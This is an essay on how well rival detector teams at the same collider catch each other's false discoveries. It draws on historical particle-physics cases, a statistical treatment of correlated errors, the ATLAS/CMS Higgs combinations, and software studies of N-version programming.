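UA2 did little to expose UA1's mistake. It had no muon chambers, so it could not check three of the six events. By the time an upgraded UA2 excluded a top quark lighter than 69 GeV in 1990, UA1 had already corrected itself and excluded one lighter than 60 GeV. UA2's 1990 analysis did use a better method than UA1's first one. It accepted only events with more than 15 GeV of missing energy, which removed most of the bottom and charm background. It also tested the shape of a distribution, so its result did not depend on predicting the total number of background events.

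### Single jets, and UA2's own anomalies

UA1 also reported a handful of "monojets" in 1984, events in which an energetic jet went off to one side and the detector recorded almost nothing on the other. The most striking event was missing 66 GeV of energy. Neutrinos could have carried it away, but so could the new particles of supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner.

UA1 had considered an ordinary explanation, in which a Z recoils from a jet and then decays into two neutrinos. It set this aside because none of the Ws and Zs it had identified came with a jet above 25 GeV. In *Interpretation of Unusual Events from CERN and DESY*, Hall, Jaffe and Rosner estimated that such Zs would account for about one of UA1's six events, and concluded that most of the monojets could not easily be dismissed. UA2 could not make a similar measurement because its detector did not surround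 the collision point completely enough.

Theorists from outside both teams found the answer. Steve Ellis's *Remembering and Celebrating James Stirling* (2019) describes a workshop in the Italian Alps in February 1985, attended by about 220 physicists. Three theorists offered competing supersymmetric explanations. Guido Altarelli suggested instead that many small ordinary sources might add up to the whole effect. Ellis then presented a calculation he had made with Ronald Kleiss and James Stirling of how often Ws and Zs appear with jets. They had followed the decays and applied UA1's selection to the results. Their method correctly described the Ws and Zs UA1 had identified, so they used it to predict the ones UA1 would have missed. They expected between 4 and 11 events with more than 40 GeV of missing energy, and UA1 had fewer than 12.

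Ellis says that UA1 and UA2 confirmed this within a few months, using more detailed simulations. He is describing his own success, but his account is plausible. The theorists needed only a better estimate of the background and UA1's description of how it had selected its events, not a second detector.

UA2 also had anomalies that year. It found events with an energetic electron, missing energy and hard jets, which looked like Ws recoiling with unusual force. According to Hall and colleagues, UA2 had three Ws with more than 25 GeV of momentum perpendicular to the beam, when about one was expected. It also had a three-sigma bump near 150 GeV in the masses of its jet pairs.

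UA1 provided a modest check on the fast Ws. It expected 1.5 of them from ordinary processes and found none. If some new process had tripled the rate, UA1 should have found four or five, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 per cent.

In *Neville and the UA2 (1983-1986) / PPRP (2001-2003) years*, Froidevaux (2022), who worked on UA2, remembers the period as exciting and confusing and lists seven kinds of false signal from the two teams. Having two detectors meant there were more anomalies to fit into a pattern, and for a while they seemed to support one another. Hall and colleagues noticed that several kinds of odd event, some from each detector, seemed to share an origin near 160 GeV, although they warned that event selection alone could create such a peak.

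### Errors the other team caught

The clearest case of a second detector catching a false discovery was at the Tevatron. In April 2011 CDF published *Invariant Mass Distribution of Jet Pairs*, a study of events with a W and two jets. CDF had found more jet pairs than expected with masses between 120 and 160 GeV, an excess of 3.2 sigma. Its *Search for a dijet resonance in events with jets* (2013) describes the excess as a bump centred on 145 GeV, about as wide as a new particle would appear given the detector's limited precision.

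DØ looked for the same bump in the same amount of data, using a very similar method, and reported two months later that it was not there. *Bounds on an anomalous dijet resonance in W+jets production in ppbar collisions* (2011) gives a probability of one in 125,000 that DØ's data were consistent with a particle produced at the rate CDF had estimated. *Legacy limits and hints of New Physics at the Tevatron* (2011) reports that the best fit to DØ's data gave about a fifth of CDF's rate, with an uncertainty as large as the estimate itself. ATLAS and CMS did not find the bump either.

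DØ had shown that the claim was probably wrong, but not why. CDF found the reason itself and published it in *Invariant-mass distribution of jet pairs produced in association with a W boson* (2014). The team suspected its simulation of jets, so it studied events in which a single jet recoiled from a photon or a Z. The detector measures photons and Zs more accurately than jets, and the two sides should balance, so the team could use any imbalance to measure the error in the jet's energy.

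Some jets come from quarks and others from gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, and the calorimeter does not respond to both in the same way. If a fraction F of the jets in a sample come from quarks, the average imbalance K is

K = F × K(quark) + (1 − F) × K(gluon)

For jets of about 30 GeV, F was roughly 0.85 in the photon sample and 0.38 in the Z sample. This gave CDF two equations, which it solved for the two unknown imbalances, first in the real events and then in the simulated ones. To match the real jets, the simulated quark jets needed 1.4 ± 2.7 per cent more energy and the simulated gluon jets needed 7.9 ± 4.4 per cent less.

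Those corrections lower the simulated mass of a 145 GeV pair with one jet of each kind by about 5 GeV, enough to matter where the predicted curve is steep. After CDF applied them, improved its model of the instrumental background and doubled its data, its results agreed with the standard theory. If CDF had doubled its data without correcting this systematic error, the bump would probably have grown from 3.2 sigma to about 4.5.

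Grannis and Montgomery describe more false discoveries at the Tevatron that a second detector caught. In 1996 CDF reported more jets at the highest energies than theory predicted, which might have meant that quarks contain something smaller. DØ published a more precise measurement in 1999 that contradicted CDF's result. In 2008 CDF reported "ghost muons", which seemed to start more than 1.5 centimetres from the collision point and made up about 12 per cent of the muons in its study. DØ looked for them the following year and measured their share as 0.4 ± 0.6 per cent.

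The last of the three was DØ's own mistake. In 2008 DØ announced the Omega-b, a relative of the proton that contains a bottom quark, with a mass of 6,165 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV) and an uncertainty of less than 20. A year later CDF found what should have been the same particle at 6,054 MeV, with an uncertainty of less than 10. The gap was about five times the combined uncertainty. In 2013 LHCb confirmed that the particle existed, with a mass that agreed with CDF's. When DØ analysed new data, the signal did not clearly appear. In 2015, seven years after the announcement, the team conceded that physicists should disregard its observation, though it had still not found a mistake.

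In data from late 1995, the team running ALEPH, one of four detectors at CERN's LEP collider, selected 16 events with four jets where it expected about nine. If each event came from two new particles that each decayed into two jets, the particles' masses should add up to the same total every time. In nine of the events the total was close to 105 GeV, where the ALEPH team expected about one such event. The teams running the other detectors, DELPHI, L3 and OPAL, saw no similar excess. In 1997 CERN ran LEP at the original energies again, and ALEPH's excess did not return. The other three teams' results had cast doubt on the excess, and the repeat run indicated that it was probably a statistical fluctuation.

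A second experiment often shows that a result is wrong without showing what went wrong. In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN were arriving 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. According to Barlow, the six-sigma effect persisted in OPERA's next run, as a systematic error would, but a second experiment, ICARUS, contradicted it. Physicists could find the cause, a badly connected optical fibre in OPERA's timing system, only by examining OPERA's equipment.

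### When both detectors agreed and were wrong

In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported more photon pairs than expected with a mass of about 750 GeV. Barlow gives the significance as 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and 2.6 in CMS. Both teams took more data in 2016 and the excess vanished.

ATLAS and CMS had reported the same two figures, in the same order, for the Higgs boson in December 2011. The Higgs turned out to be real and the 750 GeV particle did not, so the agreement between the detectors did not help physicists tell the two cases apart. They had better reason to believe in the Higgs, because theory required something like it, while nothing in the standard theory required a particle at 750 GeV. The 2011 searches also covered a narrower range of masses.

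Background alone would produce an excess of 2.6 sigma or more at a given mass about once in 215 searches, so a matching fluctuation in the second detector is unlikely in any one case. But ATLAS and CMS examine so many distributions that such a coincidence should eventually occur.

The short-lived excess in W pairs in July 2011 was a weaker example. Nautilus' *6 Graphs That Showed Landmark Discoveries—But Were Later Debunked* (2015) puts it at 144 GeV, but it was unrelated to the CDF bump at 145 GeV, which was in pairs of jets. After the excess reached two sigma in each detector, the theorist David Kaplan said that nature seemed to have "made its choice" about the mass of the Higgs.

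Four detectors can agree on a wrong result. In the 1990s all four LEP teams measured how often the Z decays into bottom quarks, using several methods, and broadly agreed. Their combined result was 3.5 sigma above the theoretical prediction. Barlow recalls that theorists loved it and proposed a new heavy particle to explain it. The discrepancy went away after the teams collected more data and improved their analyses. The need for better analyses suggests that chance was not the only cause and that the teams may have shared an error.

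At HERA, a collider in Hamburg that fired electrons or positrons at protons, both detectors, H1 and ZEUS, found more events than expected near the highest energies they could reach. They published their results together in 1997. Some theorists suggested that the extra events came from leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that would decay into a quark and an electron. This time, CDF and DØ, two detectors at a different collider, provided the check. According to Grannis and Montgomery, they quickly searched their data and together excluded the simplest leptoquarks up to a mass of 242 GeV. That ruled out a likely explanation for the HERA events, but it could not show what the events were.

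Confirmation can also mislead when teams that see nothing don't publish. In 1967 an experiment at CERN reported, at more than six sigma, that a particle called the A2 was two particles with nearly equal masses. Other physicists confirmed the result in 1969, but by 1971 the effect had disappeared. Barlow blames selective analysis and a bandwagon, in which experimenters wanted to see the split and those who did not see it failed to publish. Those experiments fired a beam at a stationary target rather than sharing a collider, but a second detector at a collider is just as little use as a check if its team publishes only when it agrees with the first.

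### Disputes still open

In 2016 DØ reported a particle with a mass of 5,568 MeV, made of two quarks and two antiquarks, each of a different kind. Combining two ways of detecting it gave a significance of 6.7 sigma. LHCb, CMS, CDF and ATLAS looked for it and found no sign of it.

DØ's result has not been refuted as clearly as that sounds. Grannis and Montgomery point out that the result from CDF, the only other detector at the same collider, differed from DØ's by only two sigma. DØ could detect muons closer to the beam, and there were hints in its data that the particle might be more common in those directions. The LHC's collisions are also different and could perhaps break up such a loosely bound particle. Grannis and Montgomery are former DØ members defending a DØ result, but they also report that the Particle Data Group, which maintains the standard tables of particle properties, regarded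 the question as unresolved in 2023. Still, four failures to find the particle make its existence doubtful, however significant the signal was in DØ's data.

The other open case is the mass of the W boson. In 2022 CDF published a measurement from all its data, 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, about seven sigma above the Standard Model's prediction. The uncertainty was half that of the best earlier measurement, but the result disagreed with every earlier measurement of similar precision, including CDF's own. The earlier CDF and DØ measurements had an uncertainty of 16 MeV even when combined, so DØ's result alone was not precise enough to settle the disagreement. The Tevatron had closed in 2011, so neither team could take more data.

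In September 2024, CMS announced a W boson mass of 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, almost as precise as CDF's measurement and in good agreement with the theory. The two results differ by 73 MeV. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty on the difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or 13.7 MeV, which puts them 5.4 sigma apart. CMS's result makes an error in CDF's analysis a much more likely explanation. However, CMS used a different collider and different methods, so its measurement cannot show where such an error lies.

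### What the count leaves out

The table lists the main claims, with UA2's anomalies and the experiments away from colliders left out.

| Claim | Strength reported | Who overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| Top quark near 40 GeV (UA1, 1984) | 6 events, 0.35 expected | UA1, in 1988 |
| Monojets (UA1, 1984) | 6 events, about 1 expected | Outside theorists, in 1985 |
| Four-jet events (ALEPH, 1995 data) | 9 events near 105 GeV, about 1 expected | The other LEP teams, then ALEPH in 1997 |
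| Too many energetic jets (CDF, 1996) | Rise above theory at high energy | DØ, in 1999 |
| Ghost muons (CDF, 2008) | 12 per cent of muons | DØ, in 2009 |
| Omega-b at 6,165 MeV (DØ, 2008) | Uncertainty under 20 MeV | CDF, in 2009 |
| Jet pairs at 145 GeV (CDF, 2011) | 3.2 sigma | DØ, after two months |
| Z decays to bottom quarks (all LEP teams, 1990s) | 3.5 sigma combined | The same teams |
| Possible leptoquarks (H1 and ZEUS, 1997) | Excess in both | CDF and DØ, by 1998 |
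| Higgs-like excess near 144 GeV (ATLAS and CMS, 2011) | About 2 sigma each | The same teams, within a month |
| Photon pairs at 750 GeV (ATLAS and CMS, 2015) | 3.6 and 2.6 sigma | The same teams, in 2016 |
| Four-quark particle at 5,568 MeV (DØ, 2016) | 6.7 sigma | Unresolved |
| High W mass (CDF, 2022) | About 7 sigma from theory | Unresolved |

Another detector at the same collider exposed as false five of the eleven claims that are no longer in serious dispute. In four others, the detectors at one collider shared the false signal. Four of the five catches come from Grannis and Montgomery, and DØ made three of those. Someone who had worked on CDF, or who wanted to save the price of a second detector, might have chosen different cases, so these counts don't give a reliable success rate.

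The list also leaves out errors that were never published. A physicist who had worked on CDF described one example on Science 2.0. In December 1988, when CDF was still the Tevatron's only large detector, its members met to discuss their search for the top quark. Two groups had found nothing. Then Kuni Kondo, who led the team from the University of Tsukuba, presented a complicated new analysis and concluded that he thought they had discovered the top quark. Nobody asked a question, and the convener called the next speaker. CDF later published a search of its early data that excluded a top quark between 40 and 77 GeV.

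CDF therefore stopped a doubtful claim without help from another detector, but it hardly reviewed the claim carefully. Half the audience had barely understood the talk, and Kondo's method later became the basis for the most precise measurements of the top quark's mass. Nobody knows how many claims are stopped inside a collaboration. If there are many, internal checking deserves more credit than a list of published errors would suggest.

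A single team can also discover its own mistake after publication. In 1984 the Crystal Ball experiment in Hamburg reported a new particle of 8.3 GeV at 4.2 sigma. Barlow records that the signal disappeared in 1985, when the experiment took more data.

The value of catching an error depends on how long it would otherwise have lasted. ATLAS had found no sign of CDF's 145 GeV bump by the end of 2011, so DØ's prompt reply probably saved physicists a few months. ALEPH's own repeat run would have removed its four-jet excess in 1997 even without the other three detectors. The mistaken Omega-b result would have lasted longer, because LHCb did not publish its measurement until 2013, four years after CDF's.

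CDF's excess of energetic jets and its ghost muons are harder to judge. In 1996 no other collider could produce jets of such high energy, and the LHC had no collisions until 2009. Without a second detector, CDF's jet result could have stood for more than ten years before anyone could repeat it, unless theorists had explained the jets sooner, as they did with UA1's monojets.

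## How independent two teams in one laboratory can be

In four of the eleven claims that physicists have since rejected, detectors at the same collider showed the same false signal, so a second team gave no warning. How often this happens depends on how independent the teams are. Two teams at CERN study the same beams, test the same theory and eat in the same canteens, so some of their errors are likely to be related.

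### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose each of two teams has a probability p of making a given false claim. If their errors are unrelated, both teams make it with probability p². If their errors are related, the probability is

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the teams' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the teams always make the same mistakes. The formula is just the definition of correlation rearranged: ρ is the amount by which P(both) exceeds p², as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by, which is p − p².

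| Chance that each team makes the false claim | Both, ρ = 0 | Both, ρ = 0.2 | Both, ρ = 0.5 | Both, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.51% | 1% |

With p at 5 per cent, a fully independent second team would repeat one in twenty of the first team's false claims. With a correlation of 0.2, it would repeat about one in four. Making both teams more careful does not solve the problem of correlated errors. If p falls to 1 per cent, an independent team would repeat one false claim in a hundred, but a team with a correlation of 0.2 would still repeat about one in five. When p is small, P(both) is close to ρp, so the second team repeats roughly a fraction ρ of the first team's false claims.

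Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a pair of detectors. Four of eleven false claims involved a signal seen in two detectors, which would suggest a ρ of about a third. That is probably too high, because a false signal in two detectors attracts far more attention than one in a single detector. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, notes that the excess ATLAS and CMS saw at 750 GeV prompted about 500 papers.

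A single value of ρ also averages over different kinds of error. Two detectors record different collisions, so their statistical fluctuations are unrelated. But if both teams rely on the same wrong prediction, ρ for that error could be close to 1.

### More data or a different apparatus

One detector with twice the data guards against chance as well as two detectors do. Suppose a detector records S signal events on top of B background events. The background varies by about √B, so the significance z is roughly S/√B. Doubling the data doubles both S and B, which raises the significance to 2S/√(2B), or z√2. Two equal detectors with independent results of z sigma also combine to z√2, because together they have the same number of events. For example, 3.6 sigma becomes 5.1 sigma either by combining two such results or by doubling one detector's data.

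The astrophysicist Peter Coles did this kind of calculation for the hints of the Higgs boson that ATLAS and CMS reported in December 2011. In *Higgs-mania Day* (telescoper.blog, 2011), he called the combined figure of 4.4 sigma naive and lowered it to about 3.7 to allow for the look-elsewhere effect. He thought this was a definite detection unless there was an unknown systematic error, which he said was always a worry "however many sigma you have".

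A separate team with its own apparatus can avoid some of the systematic errors that more data would not remove. But Junk and Lyons (2020) warn in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that the two teams' analyses often still share other systematic errors.

At Fermilab's Tevatron, physicists sometimes needed the second detector mainly for its data. Top quarks usually appear in pairs, but the weak force can also produce them singly, in two ways called the t-channel and the s-channel. Grannis and Montgomery report that the CDF and DØ teams each observed the t-channel, but neither had enough evidence to claim the s-channel. By combining their results they could claim both, and they measured the total rate to about 20 per cent. The Tevatron's physicists also knew from the outset that their search for the Higgs boson would need data from both detectors. CDF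 contributed 15 channels to the search and DØ 13.

When a discovery needs the data from both detectors, though, neither can confirm it independently. Pooling the data can also hide a mistake. Suppose a fault gives one detector a false signal of five sigma, while an equally sensitive detector shows no signal. The combined significance is (5 + 0)/√2, or 3.5 sigma, enough to count as evidence for a new particle. The difference between the two results is (5 − 0)/√2, also 3.5 sigma, which is equally strong evidence that they conflict. A laboratory that pooled its data without first comparing the results would announce evidence for a particle and miss the conflict.

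### What ATLAS and CMS have in common

ATLAS and CMS study collisions from the same beams, so a mistake about the beam energy would mislead both. In *The ATLAS and CMS combination of Higgs search results*, published by ATLAS (2011), the physicist Kétévi Assamagan describes a working group of ATLAS members, CMS members and theorists that gave both teams the same predictions of how often Higgs bosons should appear and how they should decay. The group also gave them common tools for estimating some of the background.

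The teams share software too. Both use a program called Geant4 to simulate how particles pass through their detectors, and both adopted a statistics package called RooStats for their joint work. Some institutes, including CERN itself, have physicists on both teams.

The two teams have separate detectors, and they work separately on most of the task of identifying particles from the detectors' signals. ATLAS describes the teams' software for this as "completely independent". Because their calorimeters differ, the teams need different tests to decide what counts as an electron. Each team also calibrates its own instruments and reviews its own results.

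Even the teams' statistics experts advise them separately. Junk and Lyons explain that collaborations do not form joint statistics committees, partly because each would suspect the other's experts of making its results look weaker by recommending too much caution. Once a team submits a paper, however, the journal often asks members of the rival collaboration to referee it. These referees have not spent months hearing the team's arguments, so they may notice a weakness that its own reviewers no longer see.

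ATLAS and CMS mostly rely on the same predictions but measure in different ways. A faulty calorimeter in one detector should therefore make their results disagree. A wrong prediction of the background could mislead both teams, unless each tests it against its own data.

### Pooling the Higgs results in 2011 and 2015

To combine their results, the teams had to decide explicitly which errors they shared. In late 2010 the leaders of ATLAS and CMS set up a joint group for the Higgs search. According to Vivek Sharma's slides, *LHC Higgs Combination Group*, the group had one person from each team in every role, including convenor and statistics committee representative. The group planned to practise on simulated data before using real results.

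ATLAS explains that the group combining the two experiments' data gave every source of uncertainty a name. If the group thought an uncertainty affected both experiments in exactly the same way, it used the same name in both sets of data, and the software treated the uncertainty as a single quantity. Names beginning with ATLAS or CMS were for uncertainties that affected only one experiment. When a source was partly shared, the group either split it into smaller pieces or treated it as shared or separate, whichever seemed more appropriate or more cautious. The independence of the two results was therefore partly a matter of judgement, and a wrong label would have made the combined result look more or less certain than it was.

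Each team put its data and its list of uncertainties into a file called a workspace and gave the other team a copy. Each then built its own combined workspace and did the calculation separately. When the teams met to compare answers, the results agreed very well. In November 2011, after almost ten months of work, they announced that they had ruled out a Standard Model Higgs boson with a mass between 141 and 476 GeV at 95 per cent confidence.

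Doing the calculation twice could expose a programming error or a misunderstanding of the agreed method, but not a wrong theoretical prediction, because both teams had put the same predictions into their files.

Combining results also makes it harder for the teams to keep them secret from each other. The group's draft timetable had the teams share preliminary results from real data on 30 June 2011, three weeks before a conference in Grenoble. To prepare a joint result in time for a conference, some people on each team must learn what the other team has found while their colleagues may still be finishing their own analyses.

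The joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass avoided that problem. The two teams published it after each had reported its own value. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) gives a mass of 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV, based on decays into two photons and into four leptons. The analysis included about 300 adjustable quantities besides the mass. Nearly 200 described possible systematic errors or other uncertain features of the signal, and about 100 described the background to the photon pairs.

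| Source of uncertainty | How the teams treated it | Size (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Unrelated | 0.21 |
| Energy and momentum measurements | Unrelated | 0.11 |
| Other experimental sources | Mostly unrelated; the measured number of collisions partly shared | 0.02 |
| Theory | Fully shared | 0.01 |

The shared theory hardly mattered because the teams had designed the measurement to avoid relying on it. They found the mass from the position of a bump and fitted its height to the data instead of using the predicted rate. When they fixed the rates at their predicted values, the measured mass rose by about 0.07 GeV. A search that compares the number of events with a predicted background cannot avoid relying on the prediction in this way.

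Both teams also calibrated their energy measurements against the known mass of the Z boson, so an error in that mass would have moved both results. The collaborations judged the effect negligible. Even if all the systematic errors had pushed every measurement in the same direction, the total uncertainty would have been about 0.26 GeV instead of 0.24, based on the weights in the paper, because chance was still the largest source of error.

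Both teams also ignored the same small effect. Interference between Higgs decays and ordinary photon pairs should lower the mass measured from photons. *LHC Higgs boson mass combination* (Adye, 2015) puts the shift at 0.02 to 0.05 GeV. Comparing ATLAS with CMS would not reveal it, because it lowers both results. With enough data, either team could in principle detect it alone by comparing its photon result with its four-lepton result, where the effect is much smaller.

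The second detector was more useful in explaining a discrepancy within each experiment. In ATLAS, decays to photons gave a mass 1.47 GeV higher than decays to four leptons, a difference of 2.0 sigma. Either team alone might have suspected a faulty energy measurement or two different particles. But in CMS, the photons gave the lower mass, by 0.89 GeV, or 1.6 sigma. When Adye and his colleagues combined the data, the difference between the two kinds of decay shrank to 0.2 sigma. Two different particles would have produced a difference in the same direction in both experiments, so chance is the likelier explanation.

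Working together made the teams' methods more alike. Each wrote its own version of the mass calculation, but both used the same statistical packages. For the production rates, ATLAS also adopted the more flexible treatment that CMS was already using, and this change moved the ATLAS photon result by about 0.04 GeV.

### How news connects two teams

Two teams can influence each other without a joint working group. In June 2012 only the two spokespersons and a few CERN managers were supposed to know both teams' Higgs results. But on 17 June, two days after CMS's first internal talk about its new data, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit wrote on his blog that he was hearing of an excess from both experiments. Anyone on ATLAS or CMS could have read the post, which mentioned a signal of about four sigma near 125 GeV and is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Higgs boson* (2012).

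A rumour like this can make two teams reinforce each other's mistake. Suppose one team has a small chance excess at a certain mass. The rival team hears of it and tries five reasonable ways of selecting events near that mass. A single selection fixed in advance has a 2.3 per cent probability of showing an excess of at least two sigma by chance. The probability that at least one of five unrelated selections will do so is about 11 per cent, though in practice selections overlap, which lowers the figure. If one of the five shows an excess and the first team hears of it, that team will believe it has independent support and may stop looking for errors, even though the rival would not have tried so many selections at that mass without the original rumour.

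Published results have the same effect over a longer period. In 2003 four experiments reported evidence for the Θ⁺, a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark, with a mass of about 1.54 GeV. Their results ranged from four to five sigma, and some of the physicists won national prizes. Over the next couple of years, six more experiments reported supporting evidence. Other studies, many with far more events, found nothing. One of these used the same reaction and beam energy as an earlier positive experiment and did not confirm its result.

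Junk and Lyons conclude that the particle does not exist. The possible causes they mention are poor estimates of background, bad luck, and physicists choosing their events and the mass of the signal without blinding. Ten unrelated mistakes at nearly the same mass would be an extraordinary coincidence, but once the first teams had published a mass, later ones knew where to look and which answer would be welcome.

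Measurements of known particles can drift together in a milder way. Junk and Lyons describe a study that plotted measurements of the same quantities over time and found that new values tended to stay close to old ones. Some physicists may have stopped looking for errors when they reached the expected answer. But experiments that share a systematic error would also agree too well, and a plot of the results cannot distinguish the two explanations. Junk and Lyons also recommend Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science who has written about results that later experiments did and did not confirm.

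### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers have measured correlated errors more directly than physicists have. Some safety systems compare the answers of two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnects if its two programs disagree too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Engineers calculating the reliability of such systems often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

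John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. Every program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

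Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed together.

Failures were much more strongly correlated in some pairs of programs than in others. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although by chance they would probably not have shared a single failure. The same Irvine program failed 936 times in all, and another Virginia program failed 2,297 times. Those two failed together 325 times, when two would be expected by chance. Their correlation was about 0.22, close to the 0.2 in the earlier example, even though they were written on opposite sides of the United States.

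The students had misunderstood the same things. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points being tested for whether they lay on a straight line could be in a different order. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification, which other researchers had already used, and they did not blame it for the faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

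Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said the students in it had worked too casually, the problem was too small and the testing was inadequate. They expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the shared faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. They could find no test of independence in the study that their critics said contradicted them, and they argued that its 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A NASA group then tested 20 programs written under a process much like the one the critics favoured and also found that failures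 were not independent. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that hardware parts wear out at different times, whereas a software design fault can be present in every version from the start.

Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers. A critic objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, which is right for an aircraft in flight. The objection deserves more weight for detectors than for missiles because a physics laboratory can wait. If two teams are wrong in different ways, their disagreement is a warning, so the number of joint failures overstates how often a second team would let an error through.

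Redundancy also helped a good deal. According to the reply, a single program failed on average seven times in 10,000 cases, and a majority vote among three programs reduced this to about one in 25,000, an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about one failure in 900,000 cases, a more than 600-fold improvement. Related errors therefore removed most of the benefit the engineers expected, but the remaining improvement was still worthwhile.

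Different offices and slightly different tools may not be enough to make the teams independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures. In their original paper, Knight and Leveson recommended studying how designs fail together and deliberately making them different, as hardware engineers do, instead of hoping that separate authors will differ. CERN's choice of one toroid detector and one solenoid detector for the LHC made the magnets different, but nobody made a comparable choice about the theory.

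It is also hard to prove that two versions of a program are independent enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Better programs produce fewer failures to compare. Physicists have the same difficulty, since a dozen or so known false claims are too few to show how closely two detectors' errors are related.

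The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many programs written to the same specification. If one model writes them all, they may share even more faults than the students' programs did.

### When it helps to talk less

Physicists who keep results secret are trying to avoid false agreement. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied a different danger, that scientists who share everything will abandon a good idea too soon. In his computer models, published from 2007 onwards, each scientist chooses between an established method and a new one that may be slightly better. Those who favour the new method test it, and everyone updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. Scientists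 who lose faith in the new method stop testing it, so they produce no further evidence about it.

If every scientist hears about every result, the whole community can give up on the better method after an early run of bad luck. Some scientists are likely to keep testing it long enough to discover that it works better if each hears from only a few others, although the community then takes longer to agree.

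Suppose a new method is better, but any first trial of it has a 30 per cent chance of going badly. If two teams each try it before they talk, both trials go badly only 9 per cent of the time. If one team tries it first and the other drops the idea on hearing of a failure, the laboratory loses the method 30 per cent of the time.

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that the advantage of limited communication depends on the numbers chosen for the models. The preprint calls decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", but the journal abstract omits that judgement. The criticism makes sense because one unlucky trial matters less when a community is large or its experiments are informative.

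Zollman's mechanism fits a choice between methods better than a search for a particle. ATLAS keeps recording collisions even when CMS finds nothing, so a disappointing result from one team does not cut off the other's evidence. But a team might well abandon a new way of calibrating its detector after hearing that its rival had tried something similar and failed. A laboratory could guard against this by letting each team test a new method before telling it about the other's experience. The delay would do little harm if the teams exchanged details afterwards, but never sharing them would also stop each team from adopting the other's better methods.

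## Whether rivalry brings results sooner or makes them worse

Rival teams check each other's results, and they may also push each other to work faster. Grannis and Montgomery suspect that this happened at Fermilab in 2006, when DØ published a rough answer to a long-standing question and CDF followed with a precise one. This may be the best evidence in particle physics that rivalry speeds up research, and the dates allow a partial check.

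### A race at Fermilab in 2006

Both teams wanted to measure how fast the Bs meson, a particle made of a bottom quark and a strange quark (one of them an antiquark), turns into its own antiparticle and back. If a meson starts as a Bs and survives for a time t, the probability that it has changed is

P(changed) = ½(1 − cos ωt)

where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. At the frequency CDF eventually found, a full cycle takes about 0.36 trillionths of a second. The meson travels only a fraction of a millimetre in that time, so a team needs very precise tracking close to the collision point. CDF had the better equipment for this, and according to Grannis and Montgomery it was the favourite.

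DØ got there first. On 15 March 2006 it submitted *Direct Limits on the Bs Oscillation Frequency* (Abazov, Abbott and colleagues), which put the frequency between 17 and 21 trillion per second at 90 per cent confidence. CDF presented its own result on 10 April, 26 days later. CERN Courier's *CDF measures matter-antimatter B0s transition* (2006) gives it as 17.3 trillion per second, with an uncertainty of about 2 per cent. (The press releases appear to disagree. Fermilab's *What Happened to the Antimatter?* (2006) has the meson oscillating more than 17 trillion times per second, and the CDF announcement says 3 trillion. DØ was quoting the angular frequency ω, which is 2π times the number of full cycles.)

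Grannis and Montgomery call their suspicion only a "plausible interpretation", but CDF had a reason to hurry. A week after CDF's seminar, the physicist Sean Carroll wrote in *Experimental sociology*, on Preposterous Universe, that from CDF's point of view, it was supposed to get the result first and DØ was supposed to confirm it. CDF also gave its seminar two months before it submitted its paper, *Measurement of the Bs-Bsbar Oscillation Frequency* (Abulencia, Acosta and colleagues), on 13 June.

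DØ had less opportunity to influence CDF than the 26 days suggest. CDF's data ran to January 2006, and Fermilab (2006) announced in April that 80 scientists had done the analysis just one month after data-taking ended. If that is true, CDF had its measurement by the end of February, before DØ submitted anything. CDF's internal approval was also slow. Carroll quotes Tommaso Dorigo, a CDF member, describing it as "baroque, bordering the grotesque". So CDF's result may already have been under internal review when DØ published.

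Slides by CDF's Donatella Lucchesi (2006) show that, before unblinding its data, the team had also decided to quote a range for the frequency only if background had less than a 1 per cent chance of imitating the signal. The chance turned out to be 0.5 per cent. If CDF made this rule before mid-March, DØ's news cannot have persuaded it to accept weaker evidence.

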